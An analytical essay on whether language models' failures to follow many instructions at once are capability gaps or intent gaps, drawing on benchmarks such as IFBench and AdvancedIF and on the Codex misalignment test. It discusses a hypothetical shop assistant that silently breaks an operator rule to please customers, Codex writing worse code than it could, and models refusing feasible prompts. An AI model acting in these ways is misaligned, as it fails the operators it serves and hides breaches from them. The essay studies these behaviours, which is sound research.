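# Capability gap or intent gap: why language models fail to follow instructions

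## How instruction-following failures are measured

In research on large language models, instruction following is a model's ability to produce text that meets the requirements its user or developer has set, such as a length, a format or a subject to avoid. The models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini follow a single clear instruction most of the time, but they are much less reliable when many instructions apply at once or when the instruction appeared much earlier in a long conversation. Two rival explanations for this support different expectations about whether more capable AI systems will do what people intend.

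A furniture shop might run a support assistant on such a model. Before any customer writes, the shop gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that customers normally never see. This one has ten rules. The assistant must write in British English, stay under 150 words, use the customer's name, quote the order number, link to the returns page and end with the shop's phone number. It must not use bullet points, name a competitor, give legal advice or promise a delivery date. When a customer asks where her sofa is, the assistant sends a short, friendly and correctly laid out reply telling her it will arrive by Friday. The assistant has followed nine rules and broken the one against promising a delivery date, but the reply gives no sign of this.

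Ten rules is an ordinary number. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications (software in which a language model carries out tasks, often by calling other programs) and found an average of 11.9 constraints in each. A constraint is a single, checkable requirement for an answer. A compound instruction, such as the shop's system prompt, contains several constraints that the same answer must satisfy.

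### Some terms

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces an answer one token at a time, computing each one from all the text before it. That text, called the context, consists of the system prompt, the conversation, any documents, and the model's own answer so far. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. Attention is the part of the computation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The rule about delivery dates is about a dozen tokens among possibly many thousands, and any priority it has over the rest comes from training.

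Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Post-training adds that tendency. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rewards some of the model's answers and the parameters shift to make similar answers more likely.

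The second stage, post-training, can matter a great deal. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) recounts the classic result: Ouyang and colleagues post-trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and people preferred its answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model had received no post-training, though, so the comparison shows the effect of introducing post-training and provides little evidence about the effect of adding more to a current model.

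### Two pass rates

There are two natural ways to score the sofa reply. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of constraints that a model satisfies, which here is nine out of ten, or 90%. The joint pass rate is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint, which here is zero because the shop's only answer breaks one.

For $m$ answers with $k$ constraints each, let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ satisfies constraint $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

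$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} \qquad \text{joint rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

The product sign makes the second rate harsh, since a single zero wipes out the whole answer.

The gap between the per-constraint rate and the joint rate depends on how the failures are distributed across replies. Suppose an assistant writes 100 replies, each subject to ten rules, and fails 100 of the 1,000 checks. Its per-constraint rate is 90% regardless of the distribution. Its joint rate is 0% if every reply breaks exactly one rule, but 90% if ten replies break all ten rules and the other ninety break none. If each rule has an independent 10% chance of being broken in each reply, the expected joint rate is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

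Real models' results can be close to what independent failures would produce. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten compatible instructions at a time. It followed 85% of the individual instructions and all ten in 21% of its answers. If its failures on each instruction were independent, it would be expected to follow all ten in 20%.

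Models can rank differently depending on whether they are scored by the share of individual constraints they satisfy or by the share of answers that satisfy every constraint (the joint rate). Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints. GPT-5.5 came first on both measures, at 79.8% per constraint and 64.2% joint. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B satisfied more individual constraints than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.4% against 42.1%), but it satisfied every constraint in only 12.4% of its answers, against Gemini's 39.4%. Gemini ranked third by joint rate and eleventh by per-constraint rate.

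Vasileva considers the joint rate the one that matters in deployment. The shop would surely agree, since the correct phone number does not help a customer who has cancelled her Friday appointments. But a low joint rate is easy to misread, because a model can have one while doing nearly everything asked of it, nearly all the time. Neither rate measures whether a reply admits to the breach, so an assistant that broke a rule and said so would get the same mark as one that broke it silently.

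### Scoring by program and by judge

The cheapest reliable way to check whether a response meets a constraint is to use a program, which always gives the same response the same verdict. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this approach with 25 types of constraint, each with a short piece of code to check it. If a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points, for example, the code checks whether exactly two lines begin with an asterisk or a hyphen.

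A program could check most of the shop's rules: the word limit, the order number, the phone number and the ban on bullet points. It could not reliably check the ban on delivery dates, because a search for "Friday" would miss a promise like "you won't have to wait past the weekend".

Scoring programs can also misjudge responses. Vasileva instructed models to put the final answer between markers and scored only the text between them. If the markers were missing, the program scored the entire output, which could include the model's preliminary reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers only 47% of the time. As Vasileva points out, omitting them is itself a failure to follow instructions, but it can also make a response fail other constraints that the final answer alone would have met.

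The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets a criterion. Surge, a company that built the judge-scored benchmark AdvancedIF with Meta, rightly argues that this lets researchers measure requirements no simple program can check, such as whether every restaurant in a list of recommendations is vegetarian. However, judge models make significant mistakes.

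Harada and colleagues scored the same test with a program and with GPT-4o as a judge. With five instructions per prompt, the joint pass rate was 0.574 when scored by the program and 0.815 when scored by GPT-4o. With ten instructions, the rates were 0.213 and 0.657, so GPT-4o's was about three times as high. The decline from five instructions to ten was less than half as large in GPT-4o's scores as in the program's.

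This comparison favours the program for two reasons. The program's figures match the paper's figures for GPT-4o's own answers, so GPT-4o was probably judging its own answers. Many of the constraints also involved counting letters, words or sentences, which GPT-4o does badly. When the only instruction concerned how often a letter should appear, it complied 62% of the time. A judge might do much better at a task that requires no counting, such as spotting a promised delivery date.

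However, the cause of the inflation is general. A judge that misses the one broken rule in the sofa reply raises the per-constraint rate from 90% to 100%, which is tolerable, but it also raises the joint rate from zero to 100%. Vasileva adds that the method is circular, because the judge has to track many constraints under the same conditions in which the tested models lose track of them.

A judge is more reliable when it has less to keep track of. *MultiChallenge*, a test of long conversations from Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, gives each case one yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when given these questions, but 36% of the time when they received the raw conversation and had to work out for themselves what counted as a pass.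 In the shop example, the question would be "Does this reply state or imply when the sofa will arrive?" The drawback is that the benchmark has to leave out cases where the judge can't reliably answer even the narrow question. For some constraints, Qi and colleagues instead have a model find the relevant passage in the answer and a program count its words.

Wording is another source of error, whoever does the scoring, because a model that passes one phrasing of a task may fail another. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Dong and colleagues presented each task in several close variants and gave credit only when a model solved all of them. Scores fell by as much as 61.8% of their original value, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model they tested.

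### Where current models stand

IFEval no longer separates good models from bad. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on it, and argued that developers had overfitted their models to its 25 constraint types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new types, all checked by a program. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, a prompt counts as passed only if the response meets every constraint in it. The score therefore measures how often a model meets all of a prompt's constraints together, though no prompt has more than two.

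Scores have since risen substantially but unevenly. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, listed xAI's Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and the leading Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%. In late November 2026 Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking, with 83.3%. The top score rose by less than half a point in six months, which could mean that progress has stalled or only that few of the newest models have been tested.

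Scores on MultiChallenge rose faster. One of the four skills it tests is keeping to an instruction from the first turn of a conversation, so the total is only partly a measure of instruction following. In March, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported in *MultiChallenge Update* that the best model scored 65.67 with a more accurate judge, and they asked whether 66 might be a soft ceiling. But by late October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 81.95 and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70, with margins of error too wide to be sure which is ahead.

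AdvancedIF is the closest of the three to the shop's situation. Human experts wrote its 1,645 dialogues, some with system prompts, and up to 20 criteria for each. A judge model scores every criterion, and a response must meet all of them to pass. Kutomanov reports 77.9% for GPT-5, the best model in the original study. LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF* page listed a newer figure, 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, as of June 2026. That figure is provisional because LLM Stats is an aggregator that tracks only two models on this test.

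The best models still fail about one test in five or six on each of these benchmarks. The shop's failure rate is probably higher, because it has ten constraints where IFBench prompts have one or two, and models are less likely to satisfy every constraint as more are added.

The benchmarks also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 20 points on IFBench but leads it by ten points on the joint rate in Vasileva's test. The missing markers probably explain some of that reversal. Even so, anyone who says that one model "follows instructions better" than another should specify the test.

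### Two explanations

A score records that the tenth rule failed and leaves open why.

One explanation is a capability gap: the model could not have complied in that situation. It would have been unable to follow all ten rules while composing a reply, and so missed the one about delivery dates. On this view, the failure is like any other limit on a model's ability, and scale will remove it. Scale here means more parameters, training data and computation, including computation the model uses while it answers.

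The other is an intent gap, in which the model could tell what the shop wanted and could have complied, but did something else. Perhaps its training rewarded replies that customers like, and customers like to hear a date, so the shop's rule had too little influence on its reply. The term does not imply that the model has conscious intentions. If the failure is an intent gap, a larger model with the same kind of training may keep promising Fridays, and the remedy is targeted training, which comes after pretraining and uses examples or rewards meant to improve compliance with instructions.

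## What counts as a capability gap and what counts as an intent gap

The shop's assistant broke its rule about delivery dates, and whether it could have kept the rule depends on what "could" means. The most usable definition comes from a 2021 paper about a model that writes code. That definition grew out of an older distinction between what a system is trying to do and how well it succeeds.

### Trying and succeeding

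Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea of intent alignment in 2018. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Such a system can still make mistakes. A new employee at the furniture shop who forgets the rule and promises a Friday delivery is still intent aligned, provided she was trying to follow the shop's instructions. Her colleague is not intent aligned if he remembers the rule but names a day anyway to get the customer off the phone.

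*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) treats intent as one half of the problem of building a system that behaves as people want. Developers might first get the system to try to do what people want, then make it competent enough to succeed. This division is appealing because a system with the right intent but too little competence goes wrong only by mistake, which might avoid the most damaging behaviour.

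Nobody knows how to measure whether a model is trying to follow an instruction. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that there was no mathematical definition of an AI system's intent, and that it was unclear whether the language models of the time had any. Asking the system does not settle the question, because nobody knows whether to trust its answer. If the shop asks its assistant why it promised Friday, the assistant will probably apologise and say that it overlooked the rule, but it could produce the same apology whichever explanation is true.

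Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, defines capability and alignment in *What is the alignment problem?* without mentioning trying. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. One of his examples is a customer service representative who does not answer a question. She may not know the answer, or her employer may have told her not to give it, and the caller usually can't tell which. Showing that a system is misaligned requires proving that it could have done something it did not do, which Leike considers very hard in general.

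The two definitions classify a misread instruction differently. Suppose the assistant takes "promise" to cover only formal guarantees, and so treats "it should be with you on Friday" as allowed. On a literal reading of Leike's wording, this is an alignment problem, because the assistant could have written a reply without a date and did worse than it could. Under Christiano's definition, it is an honest mistake.

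Both definitions also require specifying whose wishes count. One of Leike's examples of misalignment is an advert that plays before a music video, but a reader objected that such systems do exactly what somebody else wants. The sofa reply is ambiguous in the same way, because the customer did want a date. The shop's wishes decide this case, because the shop wrote the rule for this kind of request.

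### The Codex test

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the distinction testable by experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their paper introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on public code from GitHub. In an appendix, they conceded that it was unclear how far a language model has intentions at all, and proposed conditions that don't use the word.

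The conditions start with ability. A model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity to do X, even if that capacity is latent, meaning that the model does not show it by default. Either of two findings is enough to establish this:

1. Someone can get the model to do X by prompt engineering (rewording or rearranging the prompt), by fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery" (editing the model's internals), or by another technique that draws out an ability rather than adding one.
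2. The model is capable of some other task Y, and it could not do Y without doing X.

A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is both

- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

In the shop's case, A is a reply without a delivery date and B is a reply with one. The test requires that the model can tell which reply is wanted. An assistant that misread the instruction and could not have known that "it should be with you on Friday" was off limits does not meet this requirement, so the test gives the same result as Christiano's view here.

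These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the test can establish an intent gap but can't establish a capability gap. If every prompt and every round of fine-tuning fails, the ability may be absent, or nobody may have found the right prompt yet. A researcher who keeps trying and failing can only become gradually more confident that the ability is absent.

The second way to show capability, through performance on another task, is weaker than it looks. A model that can point out the promise in someone else's reply must understand the rule, so it can probably tell what the shop wants, but this doesn't show that it can write a reply that follows the rule. In a discussion of the test on the Alignment Forum website, one participant doubted that anyone could know from the outside that Y requires X. Another suggested that a model might use knowledge to make plans without being able to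 express it in its output, much as people have skills they can't describe.

### Correct code and buggy code

Chen and colleagues wrote the test to interpret an experiment that used 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming exercises. Each exercise describes a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program), and automatic tests check whether the model's version works. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as counting one step too far or mistyping a single character. Code with bugs like these often runs without errors but returns a wrong answer.

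They then gave Codex each problem preceded by three examples with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but did not fix the problem. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

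This result is unsurprising for a pretrained model, because a likely continuation of sloppy code is more sloppy code. Chen and colleagues thought it better to describe Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help. Codex wrote better code after correct examples, which showed that it was capable of doing so. For the other half of the test, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction asking for correct code. This assumption is very plausible, since the instruction is one plain sentence, but they did not check it, and their conclusion that the model is misaligned depends on it.

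They also inferred from the widening gap that the problem would persist or get worse with more data, parameters and training time. Some of the widening may simply reflect the larger model's higher starting score. On the full HumanEval set, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of problems in one attempt, and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%. If buggy examples reduce both scores by the same proportion, the larger model loses more percentage points. But even then, the larger model would be no less affected by the bugs in proportion to its score, which is evidence against expecting scale to solve the problem.

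Chen and colleagues themselves raised the most important objection, that the buggy examples may have been so unlike the training data that Codex could not write good code after them. The experiment would then have shown a lack of robustness, which is a capability gap. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. That is a good reason to doubt that the prompts were unfamiliar, but a weaker reason to doubt that even familiar bugs make the next problem harder to solve. A more direct check would be to fine-tune Codex briefly on correct solutions that follow buggy ones, and see whether it recovers on new problems. Chen and colleagues mentioned fine-tuning on bug-free code only as a direction for further work.

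Codex is now old, and it had none of the post-training that current models receive. The test has lasted better than the result.

### Rules that are easy one at a time

Beth Barnes, who like Leike co-wrote the Codex paper, called in a 2021 Alignment Forum post for researchers to apply the test to language models in general. She added some signs of what she called obvious misalignment. One is that a model gives a wrong answer although its other outputs show that it has the information needed to answer correctly. Another is that it does much better after a prompt change that adds no information about the task.

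Barnes also thought the largest models of 2021 could probably write a specific number of sentences but probably could not produce an answer that met four criteria at once. The second judgement is out of date, since GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in nearly two-thirds of its answers in Vasileva's test, where prompts had up to twelve constraints. The same broken rule may therefore be a capability gap in a 2021 model and an intent gap in a current one, even if the two replies are identical.

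Suppose the shop's assistant follows each of its ten rules perfectly when given that rule alone, but breaks one or two when all ten apply. Whether this is an intent gap depends on what counts as the task. If the task is to avoid promising a delivery date, the assistant can clearly do it, so the failure is an intent gap under the Codex test. If the task is to follow all ten rules in one reply, we have no evidence yet that the assistant can do it.

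The second description of the task is the right one, because the shop wants all ten. A commenter on Barnes's post made the general point that a user who prefers working code also wants it to be short, clear and elegant, so a failure on one of these counts shows misalignment only if the model could have done better on all of them taken together. Another participant agreed in principle but expected that this would rarely change the conclusion. It does change the conclusion when the instructions are compound.

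Chen and colleagues' own paper contains an example of this. They took 13 simple text operations, such as converting to lower case or removing every third character, and asked Codex for programs that performed several in a row. Each extra operation cut the largest model's pass rate by a factor of two to three. They presented this as a limit on what Codex could do, but did not apply their own test to it. They may well have been right, but a little fine-tuning on chains of operations could have changed that conclusion.

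For the shop, the equivalent would be a prompt or a short course of training that gets the assistant to follow all ten rules in one reply. An obvious prompt would tell the assistant to write a draft, check it against each rule and revise it. If that works, both sides can cite the result as evidence. The method is prompt engineering, so by the Codex test the ability was latent all along. But the assistant also uses more computation, which is a form of scale, and someone who believes in the capability gap would say that the extra computation supplied what was missing.

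### One good reply in five

Suppose the shop runs the same prompt five times and only one reply follows every rule. This variation is normal, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Could the assistant have complied in the other four runs?

Some researchers set a very low bar. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation (2025)* counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of a correct answer in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. If the chance is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

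$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 20%, that is 67% for five attempts and 99% for twenty.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts a task as feasible only if the chance of success is clearly above zero, which excludes lucky guesses. It counts a task as out of reach if the chance is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate statistically consistent with 128 failures in a row.

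Sometimes producing the right text isn't enough to show that a model has an ability, because it can happen by luck. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a perfect reply about the sofa, but it can't do customer service. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". One success in five is far more than this kind of luck would produce, but it isn't reliable.

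Two quite different models can also have the same average success rate of one in five. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes them by giving a model several attempts at each task and recording the share of tasks it solves at least once (the ceiling) and the share it solves every time (the floor). A model that always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four has a floor and a ceiling of 60%. A model that solves nine of the ten at least once, but none every time, has a ceiling of 90% and a floor of zero. GPT-4o's 21% joint rate with ten instructions, in the test by Harada and colleagues, could have come from either sort of model. It may have succeeded consistently on a fifth of the prompts and failed on the rest, or it may have had roughly a one-in-five chance on all of them. Only the second would suggest that it could usually have complied.

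A model may have a good answer among its possible outputs and still be unable to deliver it. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, and at least one of its 100 attempts was right for 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. For most of the additional problems solved with 100 attempts, Codex could write a correct answer, but choosing by its own probabilities did not find it.

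Barnes's signs of obvious misalignment fit this case badly. One sign is that a model improves when someone adjusts its temperature, the setting that controls how often it departs from the most probable next token. If a lower temperature took the shop's assistant from one good reply in five to five in five, the assistant would have been capable of complying, but blaming its intent would be odd because the developer had set the temperature too high.

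### A reminder at the end

The hardest case for the Codex test is also one of the most common. After forty messages about fabrics and returns, the customer asks where her sofa is, and the assistant promises delivery on Friday, breaking the shop's rule about delivery dates. When the shop reruns the conversation with the rule repeated at the end, the assistant follows it.

Under a literal reading of the test, this is an intent gap. Repeating the rule is prompt engineering, so the assistant is capable of writing a reply without a date. It can also tell when the shop wants one, since it follows the rule when the rule is close by. But if an employee broke a rule she had read that morning, and followed it once someone reminded her, people would say she had forgotten it, and forgetting is a limit on ability.

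Barnes counts prompt engineering as a sign of misalignment only if it adds no information about the task, which she explains as a change that would not help a human do better. These two descriptions agree for most prompting tricks. Presenting a question as a passage to complete, for example, adds no information and would not help a person. The descriptions conflict for reminders, which add no information but help people a great deal.

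The philosophers Harding and Sharadin distinguish generic abilities, such as being able to hit a home run, from specific ones, such as being able to hit one on the next pitch. They think most AI researchers treat a model as able to do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions, including the choice of prompt. The assistant withholds a date when reminded, which shows that it has the generic ability. The shop's complaint is about the specific ability to withhold one forty messages in, without a reminder.

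The natural fix is to ask what the model can do in the context where it failed. Chen and colleagues had already relied on this idea when they worried that Codex might not be capable of writing good code after buggy prompts. If capability always means capability in that context, the reminder proves nothing, because it changes the context.

If the repair is taken strictly, though, and nothing may change, the model will produce the same replies as before, and every failure becomes a capability gap by definition. Something has to vary for "could have" to mean anything, so a workable version keeps the text of the conversation fixed and varies something else.

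The shop could stop the conversation just before the bad reply and ask the assistant to list all its rules. Anyone can check this list against the system prompt, unlike an account of the assistant's motives. If the list leaves out the rule on delivery dates, the assistant has probably forgotten it. If the list includes the rule, the assistant could still retrieve it at that point. That is evidence against forgetting, but not proof, because the request may bring back a rule that was having no effect while the assistant wrote about the sofa. A question that names the rule, such as "Do you have a rule about delivery dates?", would also remind the assistant of it.

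One can also leave the conversation unchanged and fine-tune the model slightly on other rules in other conversations. If the model then follows the original rule forty messages in, with no reminder, the information must have been available to it in that context.

### Light fine-tuning

The less fine-tuning a model needs to succeed at a task, the stronger the evidence that it already had the capability. The Codex test requires only that fine-tuning use much less data than pretraining, which still allows a lot of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model into Codex took about as much computation as the original training, and it raised the share of HumanEval problems the model solved in one attempt from zero to 28.8%. Hardly anyone would say that GPT-3 could already do this. The claim would be more plausible if a few hundred examples had been enough. There is no agreed line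 between these two cases, and a participant who defended the approach under Barnes's post admitted to having no precise criterion for "minimal" fine-tuning.

What the examples could have taught is a better guide than the amount of data. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant on word limits and forbidden words, and the assistant also stops promising delivery dates, the examples can't have taught it about delivery dates. They must have made it more likely to act on rules in general, which is strong evidence of a latent capability.

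If the shop instead trains the assistant on hundreds of good replies about late sofas, it may simply learn never to mention a day, and so seem to follow the rule without using it. Harding and Sharadin give an example of such coincidental success. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 plus 34, and the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. The shop can check whether its assistant is using the rule by deleting it from the system prompt. The assistant should start giving dates again if it was following the rule, but will keep withholding them if it has only learned a habit.

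### Four points of failure

"The model could not comply" can describe several different faults. To follow a rule, a model has to understand it, retain it until it applies, give it enough weight against everything else in the context, and carry it out in its output. Giving the rule too little weight is an intent gap, while failing at any of the other three steps is a capability gap.

| Point of failure | What goes wrong | A way to check |
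|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The assistant does not see that "it's on Friday's van" is a promise | In a new conversation, ask which of several replies break the rule |
| Retention | After forty messages the rule no longer affects the reply | At that point in the conversation, ask for a list of all the rules |
| Weight | The rule affects the reply less than the customer's wish for a date does | Leave the rule where it is and add there that it overrides customers' requests |
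| Execution | The assistant aims for under 150 words and writes 170 | Make the rule clear, recent and top priority, and see whether it still fails |

The check on execution follows a general method, which *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies to multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The experimenter measures how often a model succeeds at a step unaided, and then how often it succeeds when given the correct results of the earlier steps. Suppose an assistant keeps a rule 40% of the time unaided, and 90% of the time when the rule is clear, recent and top priority. Of its 60% failure rate, 50 points come from understanding, retention or weight, and the other 10 come from execution.

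Understanding and execution are fairly easy to isolate in this way, but retention and weight are harder, because a model doesn't forget as a person does. The rule is still there, word for word, unless the conversation outgrows the context window. Saying that the model has "lost" the rule therefore means that the rule has little influence on the answer, which is also true of a rule that training gave too little weight. A reminder at the end of the prompt may act on both faults at once, because it makes the rule recent and also suggests that the shop cares about it. Emphasizing the rule in its original place is more informative, because if that works without any repetition, the model could already reach the rule.

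### Both gaps in one reply

Leike's "or both" probably describes most failures. An assistant that can keep about nine rules at a time will break one of ten, and that limit is a capability gap. The limit doesn't determine which rule it breaks. If it nearly always breaks the one that disappoints customers, training has probably given that rule the least weight, so the failure also reflects an intent gap.

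When both gaps are present, there may be no single correct way to divide the failures between them. Suppose the rule on delivery dates still has an effect in 80% of long conversations and outweighs the customer's wish for a date in half of those. If the assistant gives a date in all other cases, it complies 40% of the time. Eliminating forgetting would raise compliance to 50%, a gain of 10 points. If the developer had already corrected the weight given to the rule, so that it outweighed the customer's wish whenever it had an effect, compliance would have started at 80% and eliminating forgetting would have added 20 points. Similarly, correcting the weight adds 40 points on its own and 50 once forgetting is eliminated. Each remedy adds less while the other fault remains, so a small gain from reminders alone does not show that forgetting was a small part of the problem.

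## Why models drop constraints when many apply at once

The strongest case for a capability gap in compound instructions doesn't depend on rules that conflict or on a fixed limit to what a model can remember. It requires only that the model occasionally slips. Suppose the shop's assistant keeps each rule with probability $p$, and that a slip on one rule makes a slip on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of keeping two particular rules is $p \times p$, and the chance of keeping all $k$ is

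$$P(\text{all } k \text{ rules kept}) = p^k$$

If $p$ is 0.95, the assistant seems competent because it follows any given rule 19 times out of 20, but it follows all ten rules in only about 60% of its replies. With twenty rules, the figure would be about 36%.

The same arithmetic is a reason to expect scale to help a lot, because a modest gain in reliability on each rule greatly increases the share of replies that follow every rule. Raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the joint pass rate from 60% to 90% with ten rules and from 36% to 82% with twenty.

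The formula explains why small error rates do so much damage when many rules apply, but not why $p$ is below 1. A model that loses track of one rule in twenty would have the same joint rate as a model whose training leads it to disregard one in twenty, provided their failures were spread in the same way. Checking whether $p$ changes as rules are added can help identify the cause.

### Adding constraints one at a time

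Vasileva tested this with 36 types of constraint, 15 models and 4,527 prompts containing one to twelve constraints each, and used a program to check every constraint. In one example, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy under four constraints: never use the letter "e", write exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other constraints set an exact number of words, or require each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous sentence.

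Vasileva tried to vary only the number of constraints. A program drew combinations of constraints and discarded those that no answer could satisfy, which was about 98% of them at twelve constraints. The numerical targets came from the same ranges throughout, so longer lists did not contain stricter versions of the same rules. The constraints appeared in random order, and a constraint's position made almost no difference to whether models followed it.

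The average per-constraint pass rate fell steadily as the number of constraints $k$ grew, and closely followed

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint cut the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

With eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7% of them individually but all eight in only 5.7% of answers. With twelve, they satisfied all of them in 1.4% of answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% for satisfying every constraint when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

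In the curve fitted to the joint rate, each added constraint from the second onwards removes roughly 31% of what is left. Vasileva calls this collapse a phase transition, which suggests an abrupt change at some critical number of constraints, but the curve has no such point. Harada and colleagues found a similar regularity. A curve they fitted to results for up to nine instructions predicted the joint rates at ten with an average error of three percentage points.

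The drop in the per-constraint rate is more useful than the drop in the joint rate for choosing between the two explanations. If errors only multiplied, models would follow each constraint as often in a list of eight as on its own. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed 98.4% of constraints given one at a time and 80.2% of those given eight at a time. If errors were independent, 88% of its eight-constraint answers would satisfy every constraint at the first rate, but only 17% would at the second. Most of the drop in its joint rate therefore comes from the model following each constraint less reliably when there are more of them, rather than from its single-constraint errors multiplying.

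The effect of load is larger for some individual constraints. Models almost always met a constraint on the number and size of paragraphs when it was the only one, but they met it 40% of the time when averaged over lists of constraints of every length. They could interpret and follow this constraint, but often didn't when they were given others as well.

A capability gap explains this naturally, because a model with a limited ability to track requirements would do worse on each one as the list grew. An intent gap must also explain why a model would give less weight to a rule about the number of paragraphs when seven other rules came with it. Training may have taught the model to give weight to a single rule but provided little practice with long lists, so each rule in a long list has less influence. This explanation is coherent but less simple.

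### Why the averages do not multiply

If failures were independent, a per-constraint rate of 40.7% might imply a joint rate of 0.407^8, or 0.075%, at eight constraints. The observed rate is 5.7%, about 76 times as high.

Much of this discrepancy comes from averaging models' success rates before multiplying them. Suppose one assistant keeps each of eight rules 90% of the time and another keeps each 10% of the time. Their average rate is 50%, which gives an estimate of 0.5^8, or 0.4%, for replies that keep all eight. But the first assistant keeps all eight in 43% of its replies and the second in practically none, so the true average is about 21.5%. The estimate is too low because reliable models contribute nearly all the faultless replies.

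With eight constraints, per-constraint rates among Vasileva's 15 models ranged from 12.1% to 80.2%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three-quarters of that. This 1.5% estimate is twenty times the naive figure, but only about a quarter of what Vasileva observed.

Some of the rest comes from failures that are weakly correlated. Vasileva measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if failures on two constraints are unrelated, and 1 if the two always fail in the same answers. The mean over 601 pairs of constraints was 0.067, and just over half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. In most of the few strongly linked pairs, both constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule that sets that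 number and a rule that the sentences' first letters spell a particular word.

A correlation of 0.067 is small for any one pair, but eight constraints form 28 pairs. The beta-binomial distribution is a standard way to model this correlation, and it lets a model's reliability vary somewhat from answer to answer. Harada and colleagues tried it as one of three ways to predict joint rates. The distribution gives a joint rate of about 2.7% when applied to the rates in Vasileva's table.

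| Calculation for eight constraints | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| Average rate of all models to the eighth power | 0.075% |
| Each model's own rate to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.067 between failures | 2.7% |
| Observed by Vasileva | 5.7% |

Differences in difficulty between prompts probably account for much of the remainder. Eight constraints such as "do not use this word" and "write no digits" are far easier to satisfy than a list that includes an exact character count, which hardly any model achieved. Some answers also break most of the constraints at once because the model refused the prompt. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Vasileva took the median correlation across models, which can hide behaviour that only a few models show.

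Those refusals complicate the capability explanation, because a model that refuses a possible task may still be able to do it. Llama and Grok models refused less than 1% of the prompts they failed, so the difference in refusal rates probably reflects how developers trained the models.

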